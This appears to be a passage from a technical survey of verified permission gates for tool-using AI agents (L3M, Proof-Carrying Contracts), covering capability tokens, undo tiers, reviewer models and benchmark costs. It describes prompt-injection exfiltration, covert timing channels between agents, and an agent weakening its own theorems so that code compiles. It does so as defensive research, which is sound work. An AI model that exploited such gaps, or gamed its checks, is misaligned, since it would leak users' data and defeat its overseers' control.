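Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) designed the gate in *L3M* for agents that write their own tools. L3M is a harness, the software that carries out a language model's tool calls, and its designers at Amazon wrote it in Lean. A person gives the agent a grant, such as permission to edit two folders and fetch pages from three websites. When the agent starts, the harness creates a capability token for each power in the grant.

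A capability token is a value that a program must supply to use a power, and it also limits that power. A network token, for example, lists the websites that the program may contact. Only the module that defines a type of token can create tokens of that type, so a tool can't make its own.

Eisenach and colleagues assume that attackers can get the language model to do anything. If a web page contains instructions to upload a file to an unlisted website, the assistant may try to follow them, but the upload fails because the assistant's token doesn't cover that website.

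#### Three checks for a program

Suppose the assistant often searches a folder for unfinished tasks. It can write a Lean program to do the search. If the program passes three checks, it becomes a tool the next time the assistant starts.

| Check | What it requires | Example of a program that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Seal | The program is a single expression without unsafe code, new axioms or any way to create tokens. | It creates its own file token. |
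| Type | The program declares which of eleven kinds of effect it uses, and Lean confirms that it uses no others. | It fetches a web page but declares only file reading. |
| Surface | The agent's tokens cover the declared effects. | It declares network access, but the agent has no network token. |

The first check begins before Lean fully processes the program, because that processing can itself run code. The second lets a person see which powers a tool may use by reading the tool's type instead of the whole program.

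The assistant's calendar tool from the first section would have to declare network access and could contact only the websites on the assistant's list. But if that list includes the calendar service, the tool could still put a private file into an invitation, because the token limits where the tool can send data but not what it sends.

*Agent libOS* (2026) also lets agents write tools without gaining new powers over existing files and services. It checks every request from a self-written tool at runtime, at a single entry point, whereas L3M also uses the program's type to limit its effects before it runs.

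#### Actions that the harness can undo

L3M sorts tools by how far it can undo their effects.

| Tier | Effects |
|---|---|
| Jail | The tool changes nothing. |
| Tame | The harness can restore what was there before. |
| Feral | The harness can restore the agent's own state, but others may already have seen the change. |
| Wild | The harness can't undo the effects. |

The harness works out a tool's tier from its declared effects, so an agent can't make its own tool look safer by labelling it reversible. The word "tame" is misleading, because a tool also counts as tame if tokens limit all of its effects, even when nobody can undo them. Fetching a page from an approved website and sending code to an approved server both count as tame for this reason.

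Tame tools run without review. By default, a second language model reviews calls, such as shell commands, that the harness can't undo and that no token restricts. It judges the call safe or wild and may suggest a tame alternative. The agent can then keep the call, change it or withdraw it. If the two models still disagree after a short exchange, a person decides. Eisenach and colleagues treat this review as an additional precaution and rely on the tokens to confine the agent.

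#### Approvals tied to exact files

A Makefile contains the commands for building a program. The agent may edit one, but only a person can approve it. After approval, the harness computes a hash of the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls. A hash is a short code that changes if the contents change. If the agent later edits any of these files, the hash no longer matches and the harness refuses to run the Makefile until a person approves it again. The agent also can't add arguments when it runs an approved Makefile.

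The hash doesn't cover the source code that the Makefile compiles, and the agent may have changed that code since the approval. Compiling can itself run code, so Eisenach and colleagues say builds need a sandbox too.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests hashing the agent's configuration, including its prompt, model, tools and memory. Any change would cancel the agent's permissions until it received new ones. An assistant that updates its memory after every request would lose its permissions each time. L3M's approval depends only on the files that will run, so it stays valid when the agent changes its memory or planning rules.

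### What L3M proves

Each of L3M's main theorems is about a single check in the code that runs.

| What the theorem establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The harness creates tokens only for powers in the grant. | A check during the build, not a theorem, prevents forged tokens. |
| A new agent's powers lie within those of the agent that created it. | A person can widen the grant later. |
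| Every constant that a self-written program names directly is an approved one. | A malicious program might affect the computer while Lean loads it. |
| Under the default settings, no call skips review if the harness can't undo it and no token limits it. | The reviewer may make a mistake. |
| Undo restores a file's old contents, assuming Git returns the data it stored. | Undo can't recall data that has left the computer. |

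Eisenach and colleagues argue that the checks together confine the agent, but they don't prove it, and they say they have no safety theorem for a whole session. Ciliberto and colleagues have a theorem about the whole run, but it describes an algorithm. Someone still has to establish that the Airlock's software and the outside services meet the theorem's assumptions.

Both designs also depend on Lean. Eisenach and colleagues built L3M with Lean 4.32.0, one of the versions that accepted the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This doesn't mean that a self-written tool could exploit the fault.

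An agent could also work on L3M's source code. If a change breaks a theorem, the code no longer compiles, but the agent could weaken the theorem until the code compiles again. Eisenach and colleagues therefore recommend that someone other than the agent control the theorem statements, their assumptions and the tests. Milawa avoids this problem by comparing every new checker with Level 1.

### The cost on Terminal-Bench

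Eisenach and colleagues used 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench to measure how much work the agent could still do under L3M's restrictions. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a computer environment and tests what it leaves there. Every configuration used the language model Claude Opus 5 and made three attempts at each task. The baseline was Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, with its permission checks switched off.

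| Configuration | Solved within three attempts | Model calls per successful attempt | Tokens per successful attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.43 |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 |
| L3M with a shell, review, disputed calls approved | 40.5% | 100.9 | 12.10 |
| L3M with a shell, review, disputed calls rejected | 43.2% | 107.3 | 12.81 |
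| L3M with tame tools only | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.74 |
| L3M with tame tools only, no self-written programs | 24.3% | 41.5 | 6.17 |

The difference between Claude Code and L3M doesn't isolate the effect of the restrictions, because Eisenach and colleagues hadn't tuned L3M's prompts or tool descriptions, and Claude Code's shell could use the network, unlike L3M's ordinary shell.

The comparison within L3M is more informative. Without a shell, the agent solved about two thirds as many tasks, and the number of successful attempts fell by almost half, from 34 to 18. Self-written programs raised the score by 2.7 percentage points, or one task out of 37, so the experiment gives little evidence that they help, although five of the 18 successful attempts used them.

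Review made little difference to the success rate but almost doubled the number of model calls. About 90% of the reviewed calls ended with a verdict of safe, and the agent switched to a tame tool in about 6%. Only 2.4% ended in a disagreement that a person would normally have to settle. Each review added a median of 8.6 seconds. These experiments measured how much the restrictions hinder or slow the agent and didn't test how well they withstand attacks.

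### Who has to find the proof

The two gates divide the work differently from a shield or a proof about a whole program.

| Method | Who justifies the actions | What someone must model | What happens without a proof in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | The designer computes safe actions before the run. | How the environment may respond to each action | The agent can't start with that shield. |
| Whole-program proof | The program's author proves every possible run safe. | The program and everything it interacts with | The new program doesn't run. |
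| Proof-Carrying Contracts | The agent proves each call safe. | What tools and outside events may do to the records | The call doesn't run, but the control step continues. |
| L3M | The designers prove individual checks once, and Lean checks each new tool's type. | Which kinds of effect each operation has and whether the harness can undo them | A tool that fails its checks isn't available, but the agent keeps its other tools. |

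With Proof-Carrying Contracts, the agent only has to prove that its next call preserves the contract's clauses. It doesn't have to look further ahead, because the contract's author has already done so. The author can therefore use only clauses that the control step can preserve from every state that satisfies them.

For the charger robot, "the battery must not be empty away from the charger" wouldn't work as a clause. A robot at distance 3 with 1 unit of charge satisfies it, but no control step can get it home. The author has to require b ≥ d and make the control step drive home. A step outward then needs a proof that b − 1 ≥ d + 1, which is also the shield's test. The author has to find this stronger clause, whereas an algorithm finds it when computing a shield. But the author can use clauses and models that such an algorithm can't handle, as long as someone can find the proofs.

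### A contract that leaves something out

A contract might require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. Every call could then have a valid proof, and the family could still end up with a useless trip. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) describes a monitor with a machine-checked proof and acknowledges the same limit, since the monitor enforces the contract as written.

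The customer-service tests suggest that such omissions matter. No call broke the Lean rules, but a language model used as a judge found that 6.5% of runs with the explaining gate broke the company's written rules, compared with 9.7% without a gate. Sankar and colleagues had formalised only the rules that a gate on tool calls could enforce. The judge also made mistakes, so these figures are approximate.

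Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using another AI system to draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language, and look for bad outcomes that the contract allows. That system might show the family a trip with mismatched dates before they sign. Reusing contracts that people have already reviewed would also help. They haven't tested these ideas. An incomplete contract can still protect what it covers, so a family with mismatched bookings would have spent no more than 2,000 euros and kept its passport private.

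### A tool that does more than its description

Suppose each of the three hotels adds a 40-euro fee that the booking tool's description leaves out. Every proof is still valid and the records show 1,900 euros, but the family pays 2,020.

Ciliberto and colleagues show how to avoid this with a payment ledger. The Airlock records a 900-euro reservation before asking a payment provider for a single-use card with that limit. The ledger keeps the reservation even if the hotel charges the card much later. As long as the provider enforces its limits, the hotels can't charge more than the recorded total. The family then has to rely on one payment provider instead of on an accurate description of every hotel's fees. The parties can also agree in advance who is responsible if the provider fails.

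A designer who isn't sure what a tool does can describe it broadly. The gate may then reject useful calls, just as a shield that allowed for the faster motor kept the charger robot closer to home. For example, if the description allowed the tool to spend any amount, the agent could not prove that a booking fits the budget.

L3M must have the right list of effects for each operation, though it doesn't need to predict what a hotel charges. If the code behind "read a file" also sent the file elsewhere, a program that declared only file reading would pass all three checks. The code behind each operation is therefore part of L3M's trusted base.

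### Harm within the granted powers

An agent that follows a malicious instruction can still misuse any power it has. If the assistant has tokens for private files and the network, it can read a file and send it to an approved website. L3M lets a person grant both powers to the same agent, so the tokens alone don't enforce "no Send after FileRead".

Eisenach and colleagues suggest using two agents, one that can read the private files but can't use the network, and another that can search the web but can't read the files. The first agent sends questions to the second, which replies with summaries. If the first agent's messages total a fixed 100 bytes, at most 800 bits of private information can leave, however many web requests the second agent makes, though that is enough for a password. The limit also assumes that the agents can't communicate in other ways, such as through the timing of their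 messages, and L3M doesn't yet enforce this.

L3M has a stricter rule for programs that run in containers, which are isolated environments. Once a step in a plan has access to private files, neither that step nor any later step may use the network. Eisenach and colleagues prove that the plans follow this rule, assuming that the container software carries out each plan correctly.

Proof-Carrying Contracts can forbid a harmful sequence of actions directly, but only if the parties think of it when they write the clauses.

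### A proof that comes too late

Finding a proof takes time, and the situation may change before the call runs. In Proof-Carrying Contracts, the agent states which view of the records it used and how many control steps may pass before the call. Its proof must cover every change that could happen during those steps. If the agent allows ten steps and the proof is ready after six, the call can run. If more than ten pass, the request expires and the agent has to start again from a newer view. A longer allowance gives the agent more time but may make the required statement harder to prove, or even false.

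While the agent works on its proof, the control step prevents a breach of the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs jobs on rented computers. Suppose the budget is 100 euros, the jobs cost up to 2 euros a minute, and stopping them takes up to 3 minutes, so the control step must keep 6 euros in reserve for the shutdown. If it checks once a minute, it can delay the shutdown as long as the bill is at most 92 euros. One minute later the bill is at most 94, and the shutdown brings it to at most 100. An agent that takes too long to find a proof may lose its running jobs, but it can't exceed the budget.

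Sankar and colleagues provide some evidence that simple proofs can be fast. They replayed 252 calls that their gate had rejected because of the values the agent chose, and searched for similar calls that the rules allowed. For example, if an agent had used 60 units of a 100-unit budget and wanted to spend 70 more, the search could reduce the amount to 40. The search found an alternative and proved it acceptable in 88 cases, with a median time of 2 milliseconds. Proofs about hidden information or many possible outcomes may take much longer.

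Some actions, such as stopping the jobs before the money runs out, can't wait for a new proof. The contract's author has to include these actions in the control step. The Airlock can run that step at any time because it checked the step's proof before the contract started.
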